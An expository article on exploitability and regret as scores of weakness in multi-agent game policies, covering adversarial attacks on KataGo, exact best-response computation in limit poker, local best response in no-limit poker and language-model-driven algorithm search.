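# Approximate exploitability and regret estimates as measures of weakness in multi-agent policies

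## What makes a policy weak, and how can weakness be put in a number?

In game theory and in reinforcement learning (training software through trial, error and reward), a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. Researchers usually judge a trained policy by its results against other players, but those results don't cover untested opponents. Exploitability and regret are two scores meant to fill that gap. Exploitability is the amount that the best possible opponent would win from the policy. Regret is the amount by which a better policy would have outdone it in the same situation. Both have exact definitions, but in most sizeable games the exact values take too much computation, so researchers use estimates, which have errors of their own. Below, the target policy is the fixed, trained policy being examined for weaknesses, and a responder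 is a policy that someone searches for or trains to beat it.

The best-known case of a strong policy with an exploitable weakness comes from Go. In 2022 KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program, far above the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained responders against a frozen copy of KataGo and won more than 97% of games while it searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Their main responder lures KataGo into leaving a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture, but otherwise plays badly and loses to amateurs. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it had presumably rarely or never faced this strategy.

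ByteRL, a program for the collectible card game Legends of Code and Magic, is a similar case. It won the game's 2022 competition by a large margin, but *Learning to Beat ByteRL* (Haluška and Schmid, 2024) showed that a policy trained specifically against it could beat it easily. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) repeated the attack and reached a win rate of about 90%. Rubin also built a rival program that looks ahead over guesses at the opponent's hidden cards. One version of the rival was level with ByteRL, winning 50.5% of their games, yet the same kind of attack on the rival settled at a win rate of only 62%, about 28 points lower than against ByteRL. The attacked version was not quite the same program as the one that played ByteRL, because it sampled fewer guesses and had the opponent's card list as an input.

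### Why averages and ratings miss the hole

An average result weights each opponent by how often the target faced it, so an opponent it never faced has zero weight, however badly the target would have lost. Adding more opponents of the usual sort makes the average more precise but doesn't fix this. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that testing against fixed baselines can reward a brittle policy that happens to exploit the baselines' quirks.

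The Elo system, best known from chess, gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. That works if skill is transitive, meaning that when A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. But KataGo beats human professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat Wang and colleagues' responder, and the responder beats KataGo. No set of single ratings can reproduce that cycle. According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), Elo still has a unique fixed point when its assumptions are false, so with enough games the ratings settle and show no sign of the problem. Ratings also depend on which players are included. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) contains examples in which adding near-copies of one player quickly makes Elo's predictions worse.

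We still need a score that does not depend on a list of opponents. The usual way to get one is to assume the worst possible opponent.

### Best responses and the value of a game

Most of the theory concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Go and chess are zero-sum games in which both players see the whole board. Poker is also zero-sum but has hidden information, since neither player sees the other's cards. A poker policy must therefore give the same action probabilities in all the states that its player cannot tell apart. A game without hidden information always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but in poker or rock-paper-scissors an opponent can easily exploit a predictable player.

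*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives the standard definition of a best response as a policy that earns the most possible against a given fixed policy, the target. There may be several best responses, and at least one is deterministic. When nothing is hidden, a computer can find one in a single pass through the tree of possible games, working backwards from the endings. At each of the responder's decisions it keeps the most valuable action, and at each of the target's decisions it averages the actions' values, weighted by the target's probabilities of choosing them. Hidden information complicates the pass because the responder has to pick one action for all the states it can't tell apart.

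Now suppose a player must commit to a policy first and the opponent then chooses a best response to it. The most that the player can secure on these terms is the value of the game for that player. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order of commitment makes no difference. If u₁ is player 1's expected payoff and π₁ and π₂ are the two policies,

max over π₁ of (min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂)) = min over π₂ of (max over π₁ of u₁(π₁, π₂)).

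Both sides equal the value for player 1, and player 2's value is its negative. Two policies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing policy alone. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium policies are exactly those that secure the value. A player who uses an equilibrium policy in each seat and takes each seat half the time cannot lose on average to any opponent.

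An equilibrium policy is guaranteed only not to lose, and it may fail to exploit most of a weak opponent's mistakes. The guarantee does not hold in games with three or more players or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, which is a large part of why research on exploitability focuses mostly on two-player zero-sum games.

### Exploitability and NashConv

The definition of exploitability follows from asking how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. Let π₁ and π₂ be what the target plays in the first and second seat, b₁ a best response to π₂, and b₂ a best response to π₁. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for research on games, has the formulas in their cleanest form. Each player's incentive to deviate is the gain from switching to a best response:

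δ₁ = u₁(b₁, π₂) − u₁(π₁, π₂)

δ₂ = u₂(π₁, b₂) − u₂(π₁, π₂)

NashConv = δ₁ + δ₂

Exploitability = NashConv / 2

In a zero-sum game the two subtracted terms cancel, because u₁(π₁, π₂) and u₂(π₁, π₂) add up to zero. That leaves

Exploitability = (u₁(b₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, b₂)) / 2,

which is what a best responder wins per game when it plays half its games in each seat. The score is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

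Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define exploitability for a single seat, as the best responder's winnings beyond the value of the game. This definition requires knowing that value, since a seat's built-in advantage would otherwise look like a weakness in the opposing policy. Averaging over both seats removes this requirement because the two values cancel. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that one can then compute a policy's exploitability without having solved the game.

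Some papers report NashConv and others report exploitability, which is half as large in two-player games, so a reader who confuses them will misjudge a policy by a factor of two. Timbers and colleagues used a standard learning method to train a policy for Leduc poker, a toy version of the game. Its NashConv was 4.78, so a best responder would win 2.39 per game from it. A policy that picks its actions uniformly at random does slightly better, with a NashConv of 4.74. Yet the trained policy lost only 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium opponent. That opponent played safely and didn't try to exploit this policy's particular errors, so it won less than a third of what a best responder would have. In full-sized poker, too, some programs are highly exploitable even though their match results don't show it.

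Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give two reasons for preferring exploitability as a target. If a policy's exploitability is zero, no opponent can do better than tie with it on average. And in complex games, they say, even a low positive value tends to go with reliably winning in practice. Exploitability is less useful for comparing policies that score high on it. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A best responder beats both every time, so both have the maximum exploitability, even though the first program is clearly better. For policies like these, the difficulty of finding the winning line matters more, but exploitability doesn't measure it.

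### Fixing the target leaves a single-agent problem

Finding an equilibrium is hard partly because the best policy for each player depends on the other's policy, which is also changing. Fixing the target's policy removes this difficulty. The responder can then treat the target's moves as chance events, like the deal of the cards, because the target replies with fixed probabilities. This makes the game an ordinary single-agent decision problem (with hidden states, if the game has hidden information), and the optimal policy for that problem is a best response to the target.

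Any single-agent reinforcement learning method can be used to attack a fixed policy, because the policy's replies can be treated as a fixed source of chance. Haluška and Schmid attacked ByteRL this way. They recorded more than 125,000 games of ByteRL against itself, trained a network to imitate its moves, and then improved that network by reinforcement learning against the fixed ByteRL. A responder trained this way doesn't need to be good at the game in general, and usually it isn't. Li and Huang warn that a full best response to an imperfect model of an opponent can itself be highly exploitable. If the target adapts during the match, its replies are no longer a fixed source of chance, and the problem no longer reduces to single-agent learning.

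### A worked example

Rock-paper-scissors counts as a game of hidden information because each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The equilibrium policy plays each action a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose the target policy plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2.

| Responder always plays | Wins against | Loses against | Expected payoff |
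|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | scissors (0.2) | paper (0.3) | −0.1 |
| Paper | rock (0.5) | scissors (0.2) | 0.3 |
| Scissors | paper (0.3) | rock (0.5) | −0.2 |

Always playing paper is the best response. Mixing in other actions lowers the payoff, because a mixture earns the weighted average of its actions' payoffs. The game is symmetric, so the other seat gives the same result. The target's exploitability is therefore 0.3, and its NashConv is 0.6.

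Suppose the target plays in a league against ten opponents, of whom five always play rock, four always play scissors and one always plays paper. Its average payoff is (5 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 − 0.3) / 10 = 0.1 per game, even though it loses an average of 0.3 per game to the paper player. If the paper player were not in the league, the target would beat every opponent on average.

If the responder can play only rock and scissors, perhaps because its training never led it to try paper or its designers left paper out to save time, the best it can score is −0.1, by always playing rock. The target has not changed, so its exploitability is still 0.3, but this responder finds no weakness in it.

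An imperfect responder gives a lower bound on exploitability because exploitability is a maximum over all possible responders, and no single responder can earn more than that maximum. This is true in each seat, so it is also true of the average of the two. Wang and colleagues describe their results against KataGo in these terms. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, a responder that plays both colours equally often and wins 97% of its games earns an average of 0.94 per game, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

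The figure is only a lower bound on exploitability. A high figure proves a weakness, because a responder has already exploited it. A low figure may mean that the target is sound or that the responder is poor, and we can't tell which from the figure alone. A negative figure adds no information, since exploitability is always at least zero. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a later KataGo trained on examples of the ring attack never lost to the original responder. After further training against this new version, the responder won 92% of games against the same program. The exploitability figures in *FootsiesGym* (2026), a fighting-game benchmark, also come from trained responders and have the same limitation.

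The lower bound applies to a responder's expected winnings, but an experiment measures its winnings over a finite number of games, so luck can push the estimate above the true exploitability. In the example above, testing the paper responder for 100 rounds will give an average above 0.37, which is more than the true exploitability, roughly one time in six.

### Regret in a scenario

Exploitability is one number for a whole game. It does not tell anyone where in the game the trouble lies. Regret is a way to ask the question place by place. A scenario is one starting configuration of the environment, such as the positions of the ball and the players on a football pitch; many papers call it a level. For a single agent, Samvelyan (2025), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, defines regret in a scenario as the expected return of the optimal policy there minus the expected return of the current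 policy. With an opponent on the pitch, the definition must also fix who that opponent is. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, use the target itself:

Regret(θ) = V(θ; optimal, target) − V(θ; target, target).

Here θ is the scenario, and V(θ; A, B) is policy A's expected return when it plays against B from θ. The first term is a cross-play value, and the second is the target's self-play value.

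Subtracting the self-play value separates mistakes from bad luck. Suppose a scenario starts with the other side's striker alone in front of an open goal. The target concedes, but so would any policy, so the regret is about zero. Now suppose the target's own striker is there instead, and the team scores only half the time when a better policy would nearly always score. The target's return is decent, but the regret is large. A search for scenarios with low returns would find the first case, which doesn't help anyone improve the policy.

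"Optimal" in the regret formula can mean either "equilibrium" or "best response to the target", and the two readings can give different results. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the equilibrium policy earns 0 against the target and the target earns 0 against itself, so the first reading gives a regret of 0, which doesn't reflect the target's weakness. Under the second reading, the first term is the 0.3 that paper earns against the target, so the regret is 0.3, the same as the exploitability.

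Under the best-response reading, regret over a whole symmetric zero-sum game equals exploitability. A policy that plays against its own copy must earn the same payoff in both seats, and the two payoffs must add up to zero, so each is zero. The self-play term in the regret is therefore zero, which leaves the best response's payoff against the target. In a game with value zero, that payoff is the exploitability.

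In a single scenario the two measures generally differ, because few scenarios are symmetric. For example, a team that starts with the ball near the opposing goal has a positive self-play value, so subtracting that value changes the result. If the scenario is treated as its own game, its regret is the deviation gain δ for one seat, and the regrets of the two seats add up to that game's NashConv. Averaging regret over scenarios can overstate what a single responder could gain, because each scenario's regret assumes a best response made for that scenario. A responder that cannot tell which scenario it is in may gain less than the average, but never more.

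Here too, the true best response usually can't be found, so Samvelyan and colleagues use known policies instead. The lower-bound argument still applies. If the substitute policy is rock, the estimated regret in the example is −0.1.

Regret has an older meaning in online learning, where it measures a learner over a series of rounds rather than a fixed policy in a scenario. *Learning not to Regret* (2023) defines it for a learner that chooses a strategy each round and then sees what every action would have paid. The learner's cumulative regret is the total that the best single action would have earned over all the rounds, minus what the learner earned. A good learner keeps this total growing more slowly than the number of rounds. If the rock-paper-scissors target plays 100 rounds against someone who always plays paper, it loses 0.3 per round on average. Always playing scissors would have won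 1 per round, so the target's expected cumulative regret is 100 × (1 + 0.3) = 130. Its regret in the scenario sense is still 0.3, because that compares the target with the best response to the target itself. The two ideas are connected in two-player zero-sum games: if both learners' cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. From here on, "regret" without an adjective means regret in a scenario.

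### Searching for many weaknesses at once

A search that only maximises regret tends to return one bad scenario and many near-copies of it. Quality-diversity methods instead look for many different high-scoring examples. They need a score, here the regret, and a descriptor, which is a few features that identify the kind of example, such as where on the pitch the ball starts. These features define a grid, called the archive, with room for one example per cell. Samvelyan's thesis describes how the simplest method, MAP-Elites, works. The program first puts some random examples into the archive. It then repeatedly picks one at random, changes it slightly, scores the result and works out which cell it belongs to. The new example goes in if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the example already there. After many rounds, the archive holds the best example found of each kind. In a regret-guided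 search for scenarios, the archive becomes a map of where the target goes wrong. Because scenarios are kept according to their estimated regret, errors in that estimate carry over into the map.

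## What has exact exploitability shown in the games where it can be computed?

Researchers have computed exploitability exactly, using a true best response rather than an approximate one, in a few large games. The best-studied is heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Researchers thought the exact calculation was infeasible for this game until 2011, when *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues) reduced it to about a day. The calculation is still infeasible for no-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet.

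### Walking the game tree

The conventional method visits every state of the game once. A program follows each line of play from the deal to its end, tracking the probability that the deck and the target's policy produce it. The responder can't see the target's cards, so at each ending the program adds up the payoffs against every hand the target might hold, weighting each by the probability that the target was dealt that hand and played it this way. The program then works backwards as it would in a game without hidden information, except that it adds the values of the target's and the deck's branches instead of averaging them, because the weights already include the probabilities. The total at the root is what a best response wins from the responder's seat, and a second walk covers the other seat.

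In a game with a deck of one ace, one king and one queen, each player antes 1 and is dealt one card. The responder holds the king, and the target can bet 1 more. Suppose the target bets 90% of its aces and 20% of its queens. It is equally likely to hold either card, so it holds the ace and bets with probability 0.45, and holds the queen and bets with probability 0.10. Over these hands, calling is worth 2 × 0.10 − 2 × 0.45 = −0.70. Folding always loses 1, so it is worth −0.55, and a best response folds. If the target bet half its queens instead, the queen's probability would rise to 0.25. Calling would then be worth −0.40 and folding −0.70, so a best response would call.

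Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. A machine that examined three billion states per second would need about ten years to examine them all once.

### From ten years to a day

The most important of Johanson and colleagues' four changes was to walk the public tree, which branches only on the bets and shared cards that both players can see. The target can't see the responder's hand, so its action probabilities are the same whichever hand the responder holds. Yet the conventional walk looks them up again for each of the responder's hands, of which there can be up to 1,326. On the public tree, the program passes down a list of probabilities for all the target's hands and returns a list of values for all the responder's hands. Lookups are slow when a policy fills many gigabytes of disk, and Johanson and colleagues estimate that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

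The next speedup is at the showdown, when the players compare hands. With five shared cards on the table, each player can hold any of 1,081 hands, and comparing every pair takes over a million steps. Because only the order of the hands matters, the program instead sorts them by strength and moves up the list, keeping running totals of the probability that the target's hand is weaker, equal or stronger. Two players can't hold the same card, so it subtracts the probability of the target's hands that contain either of the responder's cards, then adds back that of the one hand containing both, which it has subtracted twice. This gives exactly the same answer 7.7 times faster.

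The program can shrink the game tree further by grouping cards that differ only in suit. A two of hearts is worth as much as a two of spades until later cards make one suit matter, so the program can examine one member of each equivalent set and count it once for every member. This makes the tree 21.5 times smaller, but it works only if the target's policy also treats equivalent cards alike.

Finally, parts of the public tree that don't overlap can be solved separately. Seven betting sequences lead from the first round to the second, where there are 1,755 essentially different sets of three shared cards. Counting both seats, this makes 24,570 subgames. Each takes about 4.5 minutes to solve, for a total of 76 processor-days. Splitting them among 72 processors cuts the wait to just over a day.

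The ten-year figure understates the improvement because it is based on a machine far faster than a single processor. Johanson and colleagues describe the savings as independent. If the first three multiply, they cut the work by a factor of about 18,000, and the computation that took 76 processor-days would have taken nearly 4,000 processor-years without them. None of the changes uses approximation, so the results are exact up to rounding.

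### Match results against exact values

Johanson and colleagues then evaluated more than three dozen policies, including some trivial ones that give a sense of scale. A program that always folds is exploitable for 750 mbb/h (thousandths of a big blind, the larger forced bet, per hand), one that always calls for 1,163, and one that always raises for 3,698. Human professionals reckon that a strong player should win at least 50 mbb/h.

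The more interesting targets were seven entrants to the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, whose developers cooperated. Rockhopper ranked first, so the table below lists each program's match result against Rockhopper with its exact exploitability.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
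| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Five of the seven programs are within 9 mbb/h of each other in the match column, but their exploitability ranges from 135 to 399. The top-ranked program was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean, which it narrowly beat. PULPO did better than GS6.IRO against Rockhopper but was more exploitable. PULPO was designed to always take the same action in the same situation, giving up worst-case safety to win more from weak opponents. This helped it win the competition's bankroll event, which rewards total winnings against all the entrants.

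The table also shows how well Rockhopper performs as a responder. Its winnings from each program are a lower bound on that program's exploitability, and only the exact values in the right-hand column show how loose the bound is. Rockhopper won 77 from Littlerock, or 18% of Littlerock's exploitability of 422, but only about 2% of PULPO's 399 and 1% of Hyperborean.TBR's 141.

A program can have high exact exploitability without soon losing that much to actual opponents. Even the least exploitable of these programs could lose 135 mbb/h, more than two and a half times the professional's target, but Johanson and colleagues think an adversary is unlikely to win that much without knowing the program's complete policy in advance.

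### Training in a simplified game

Developers built most of these programs the same way. Limit hold'em was too large to solve directly, so they grouped similar hands together, solved the resulting smaller game, and used its solution in the real one. They often solved the smaller game with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which tracks regret in the online-learning sense separately at every decision. Its average policy approaches an equilibrium over many rounds of self-play.

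Developers had assumed that a finer grouping would give a less exploitable policy, but in experiments on a toy poker game it sometimes made the policy much worse. Johanson and colleagues then tested four grouping methods in limit hold'em. With each method, exploitability fell every time they enlarged the simplified game, though with diminishing returns.

Training longer on a simplified game can make a policy more exploitable in the real one. Johanson and colleagues ran CFR for billions of iterations on two simplified games of equal size and computed the exploitability of the resulting policies in real limit hold'em at intervals. Exploitability in the real game dropped quickly at first, then rose slowly for the rest of training, while exploitability in the simplified games kept falling. This is a form of overfitting in which the policy keeps adapting to details of the simplified game that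 are false in the real one. A developer who monitored only the simplified game would have seen steady progress and kept training.

Polaris, a program that played human experts in 2008, included some policies trained with altered payoffs to make them more aggressive. One of them, which received 7% extra in training whenever it won, was slightly less exploitable in the real game than a policy trained with the true payoffs, at 227 mbb/h against 235. Training with the wrong payoffs should have made it a little more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the altered payoffs may have masked some of the errors introduced by grouping hands, but they leave the question open.

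Exact exploitability also made it possible to say when the game was finished. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, announced that limit hold'em is "essentially weakly solved". A game is weakly solved when someone has a policy that secures its value from the start of play, and "essentially" covers the small remainder: the final policy is exploitable for 0.986 mbb/h. The computation also proves that the dealer has a significant advantage, as players had long believed. The proof is possible because best responses bracket the value of the game. In the notation used earlier,

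u₁(π₁, b₂) ≤ value for player 1 ≤ u₁(b₁, π₂).

The left side is the least π₁ can win against any opponent, and the right side is the most any opponent can win against π₂. The gap between them is NashConv, which is twice the exploitability, so this policy determines the dealer's advantage to within about 2 mbb/h.

### Exact values for learned policies

Research on deep reinforcement learning, which represents policies with neural networks, had long lacked such a benchmark. In the earlier papers that Rudolph and colleagues list, the largest game with exact exploitability values is a version of Liar's Dice with 24,576 information states (situations as one player sees them). Many of those papers used only Leduc poker, which has 936. Rudolph and colleagues argue that these games are too small to be informative. A learner in Leduc meets the same few situations repeatedly and has to get the probabilities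 precisely right, whereas a learner in a large game has to play well in situations it has never visited.

They therefore wrote code to compute exact exploitability in five larger games. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which the players can't see each other's moves. In Hex, each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board. The five games each have between 6 million and 27 million information states, and the largest has 29 billion states in all.

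The method avoids storing the game tree. It represents a policy as a list of probabilities, one for each sequence of actions a player might take, giving the chance that the player's own choices would follow that sequence. If x and y are the two players' lists and the matrix A holds the payoffs, weighted by chance, the first player's expected payoff is xᵀAy. Multiplying A by y gives the value of each of the first player's sequences against a fixed opponent, and one backward pass then finds the best response. This representation is about a thousand times more compact than the tree, but the matrix is still too big to store, so the program regenerates its entries as needed. On a 24-core machine, a best response took between 11 and 47 seconds, while OpenSpiel's standard routine ran out of memory on all five games.

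The target is a neural network, so a program must first query it at every information state and record its outputs in a table. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses the same software for one of the tic-tac-toe games, describes this step. The resulting exploitability is exact for the table, and therefore for the network, apart from numerical error in the network's outputs.

Rudolph and colleagues used this tool to compare seven learning algorithms. Three were generic policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy towards actions that turned out well. Three others were built on game-theoretic procedures with proven convergence: fictitious play, double oracle and CFR. The seventh, R-NaD, was a specialised policy-gradient method. For each game and algorithm, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, for a total of 7,000 training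 runs of 10 million steps each. None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the generic methods. R-NaD and the algorithm based on fictitious play matched or came close to the generic methods in some cases, but those based on double oracle and CFR were mostly far behind.

Rudolph and colleagues suspect that poor tuning led to the widespread belief that generic methods fail in games with hidden information. The methods performed best when their bonus for acting randomly was set between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries default to 0.01 or less. Rudolph and colleagues also think that tuning by match results may have hidden the benefit of a larger bonus, because such results can run in cycles, making it hard to tell which setting is better.

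Rudolph and colleagues stress the limits of their evidence: four of the five games resemble one another, only one method represented each game-theoretic family, and different settings or longer training might change the ranking. The concern about settings was reasonable, because Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tuned generic baselines and got lower exploitability than Rudolph and colleagues had reported. Fan and Farina's own method then beat those baselines by more than 15% in three of the games. They also trained it for no-limit hold'em, where it won 33 ± 19 mbb/h over a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program, but its exploitability in that game is unknown.

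Rudolph and colleagues also played the trained policies against one another, and the match results largely tracked exploitability. This seems to conflict with the poker results. The most likely explanation is that the algorithms in this study differed so much in quality. In one of the Hex games, at least half of the settings tried for the double-oracle method gave an exploitability of 1, which means a best responder wins every game. Policies that bad tend to lose to ordinary opponents too. The poker entrants were all competent, and match results between competent programs are a poor guide to their worst-case performance.

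### Judging algorithms that language models discover

In 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind put exact exploitability to a new use, as the score in an automated search for algorithms. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of CFR. Their system ran each new version on four small games and favoured the versions that reached the lowest exploitability. They then tested the winner on 14 other games. Over all 18 it had the lowest exploitability on 15, compared with the best algorithms designed by people. (Some of these games have three or more players, so even a score of zero would not guarantee against losing.)

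The calculation has no sampling noise, so Li and colleagues could also remove parts of the code and measure what each contributed. Removing one feature, which adjusted the algorithm to how erratic its regrets were, typically made exploitability about seven times higher on the training games but only 7% higher on the unseen games. The language model had fitted that feature to its four training games, much as the poker policies had fitted their simplified game. A simpler version with only three core ideas typically had exploitability about 24% lower than the full version's on the unseen games. These results come from a single run of the search, on games with fewer than 350,000 information states.

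In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, the same four researchers used exploitability only as a test after the search. The language model wrote programs that look ahead during play, and the search selected them for beating a series of opponents. To compute exploitability, the researchers ran each program 20 times at every information state of three small games and averaged its choices. A best response can exploit sampling errors in these averages as well as the program's real faults, so the figures are probably slightly too high.

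The evolved look-ahead procedure, used alone, lowered exploitability in Leduc poker from 1.52 to 0.95 per game, where random play scores 2.37. This is still far from equilibrium, since 100 iterations of ordinary CFR reach 0.10. Another evolved component guessed the opponent's hidden cards from the opponent's actions. It had worked well against the opponents met during the search, but averaged over all test conditions, it barely changed exploitability in the simplest game and slightly raised it in the other two. The researchers attribute this to a best responder's ability to act in ways that make the guesses wrong.

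## How does local best response find a lower bound in no-limit poker?

Players in no-limit hold'em can bet any amount up to the chips they have left, so the two-player game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ in limit hold'em. That is too many to calculate exploitability exactly, so until 2016 researchers could compare no-limit programs only by their match results. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) then introduced local best response (LBR), a responder that needs little computation and looks only one action ahead. LBR plays ordinary hands against the target without working out a complete counter-policy, and its average winnings estimate a lower bound on the target's exploitability.

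### How LBR chooses an action

A hand of hold'em has four betting rounds, one after each player is dealt two private cards, one after three shared cards are dealt, and one after each of two more shared cards. LBR must be able to look up what the target would do with any private cards in any public situation. At each of its turns, LBR takes four steps.

1. It updates the probability of each pair of cards that the target might hold. At the start, all 1,225 pairs that don't include LBR's own cards are equally likely. After each of the target's actions, LBR multiplies every pair's probability by the chance that the target would take that action with that pair, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule. In the earlier three-card example, where the target bets 90% of its aces and 20% of its queens, a bet raises the probability of the ace from 50% to 82%.
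2. It computes its chance of winning at the showdown by running through every way the remaining shared cards could fall and comparing its hand with each of the target's possible hands, weighted by their probabilities.
3. It values each action as if nobody will bet again. After LBR acts, the target may fold at once, but otherwise both players check or call until the showdown.
4. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no action is worth more than zero.

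Let P be the pot, c the amount LBR must add to call, and w its chance of winning. Folding is worth 0, because chips already in the pot are gone either way. The other values are

call (or check, if c = 0): w × P − (1 − w) × c

bet b more: f × P + (1 − f) × [w′ × (P + b) − (1 − w′) × (c + b)].

Here f is the chance that the target folds to the bet, averaged over its possible hands, and w′ is LBR's chance of winning against the hands it doesn't fold. LBR has to compute w′ separately because a sensible target folds its weaker hands, leaving stronger ones.

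Suppose the pot is 100, there is nothing to call, and LBR has an even chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. LBR also considers a bet of 100, to which the target would fold 40% of the time. Against the hands that call, LBR's chance of winning is only 45%. The bet is worth

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 200 − 0.55 × 100) = 40 + 21 = 61,

so LBR bets. When the target calls, the bet does worse than checking, at 35 against 50, and the folds make up the difference. With the same 45% chance after a call, betting would beat checking whenever the target folded more than about 23% of the time.

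### Why the winnings are a lower bound

The bound holds even though the assumption that nobody will bet again is usually false. LBR may misjudge the value of its actions, but it chooses them using only its own cards, the public play and the target's policy, which a best responder also knows. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, like those of any other responder. Lisý and Bowling also played every deal twice with the seats swapped, so the winnings are averaged over both seats, as exploitability is.

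The bound would fail if LBR used information that a real opponent couldn't have. Some programs respond to an unfamiliar bet by randomly picking a similar bet that they can handle and replying to that instead. If LBR looked up the program's reply and the program then acted on the same random pick, LBR would be choosing its bet with the result of that pick already available. To prevent this, Lisý and Bowling estimate the reply probabilities from several picks and make a new pick for the actual move.

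LBR takes less computation than an exact calculation, but it still takes time because it must look up the target's reply with every possible hand after every bet it considers. With 56 bet sizes, a batch of 1,000 hands took up to eight hours, though many batches could run at once. Lisý and Bowling averaged most of their results over 100,000 hands.

### The value of waiting

LBR's valuation leaves out the option of checking now and betting later. Suppose the pot is 100, one shared card is still to come, each player has 1,000 chips left and the target never folds. LBR has a 60% chance of winning, but the last card will change that to either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. LBR values going all-in (betting everything) at 0.6 × 1,100 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 260 and checking at 0.6 × 100 = 60, so it goes all-in. A player who checks can go all-in after the good card, which is worth 890, and check again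 after the bad one, which is worth 30. Waiting is therefore worth 460 on average, 200 more than going all-in immediately.

Lisý and Bowling measured this loss against a policy that always calls, whose exploitability they could work out by hand. The best response is to wait for the last card and go all-in with any hand that is more likely than not to win. It bets on half of its hands and wins three-quarters of those bets. With 200 big blinds per player, it gains 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet from the first round, and 49 when it had to check or call through the first two rounds.

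Early bets have another drawback when the target can fold. A large bet makes the target fold while the pot is still small, before it can make a mistake that loses more money.

### Results on competition programs

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition: the 2013 and 2014 versions of Hyperborean, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. The 2016 winner's developers couldn't take part in time. All four programs had learned to play a simplified game, with similar hands grouped together and only a few bet sizes. The table shows LBR's winnings in mbb/h. "Last two rounds" means that LBR only checked or called in the first two rounds.

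| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Also a pot-sized bet and all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Even after allowing for sampling error, every program lost more than 3,180 mbb/h to the LBR variant that did best against it. That is more than four times the 750 mbb/h a player loses by folding every hand. Because LBR gives only a lower bound, a worst-case opponent could win even more. By comparison, the winning margin in each match between the top three programs in the 2016 competition was less than 24 mbb/h.

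The programs had two obvious sources of error, the grouping of hands and the rounding of unfamiliar bets to familiar ones. To separate them, Lisý and Bowling limited LBR to the bet sizes Hyperborean had used in training, so Hyperborean never had to round. LBR still won 4,743 from the 2013 version and 4,789 from the 2014 version. Most of the measured weakness must therefore come from grouping hands. Schmid blames the rounding of bets, but the Hyperborean results don't support that as the main cause for these programs.

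### More options can give a worse estimate

Local best response (LBR) won 3,763 from Slumbot with 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, but only 763 when the same sizes were available from the first round. Against Hyperborean 2013, it won 619 with 56 bet sizes in every round and 1,048 with no bets. Extra options can hurt LBR, though they can never hurt a true best responder, because LBR takes any bet that looks better than checking to the end, even if waiting would have been better. Timbers and colleagues single out this sensitivity to the available bets as a defect of the method.

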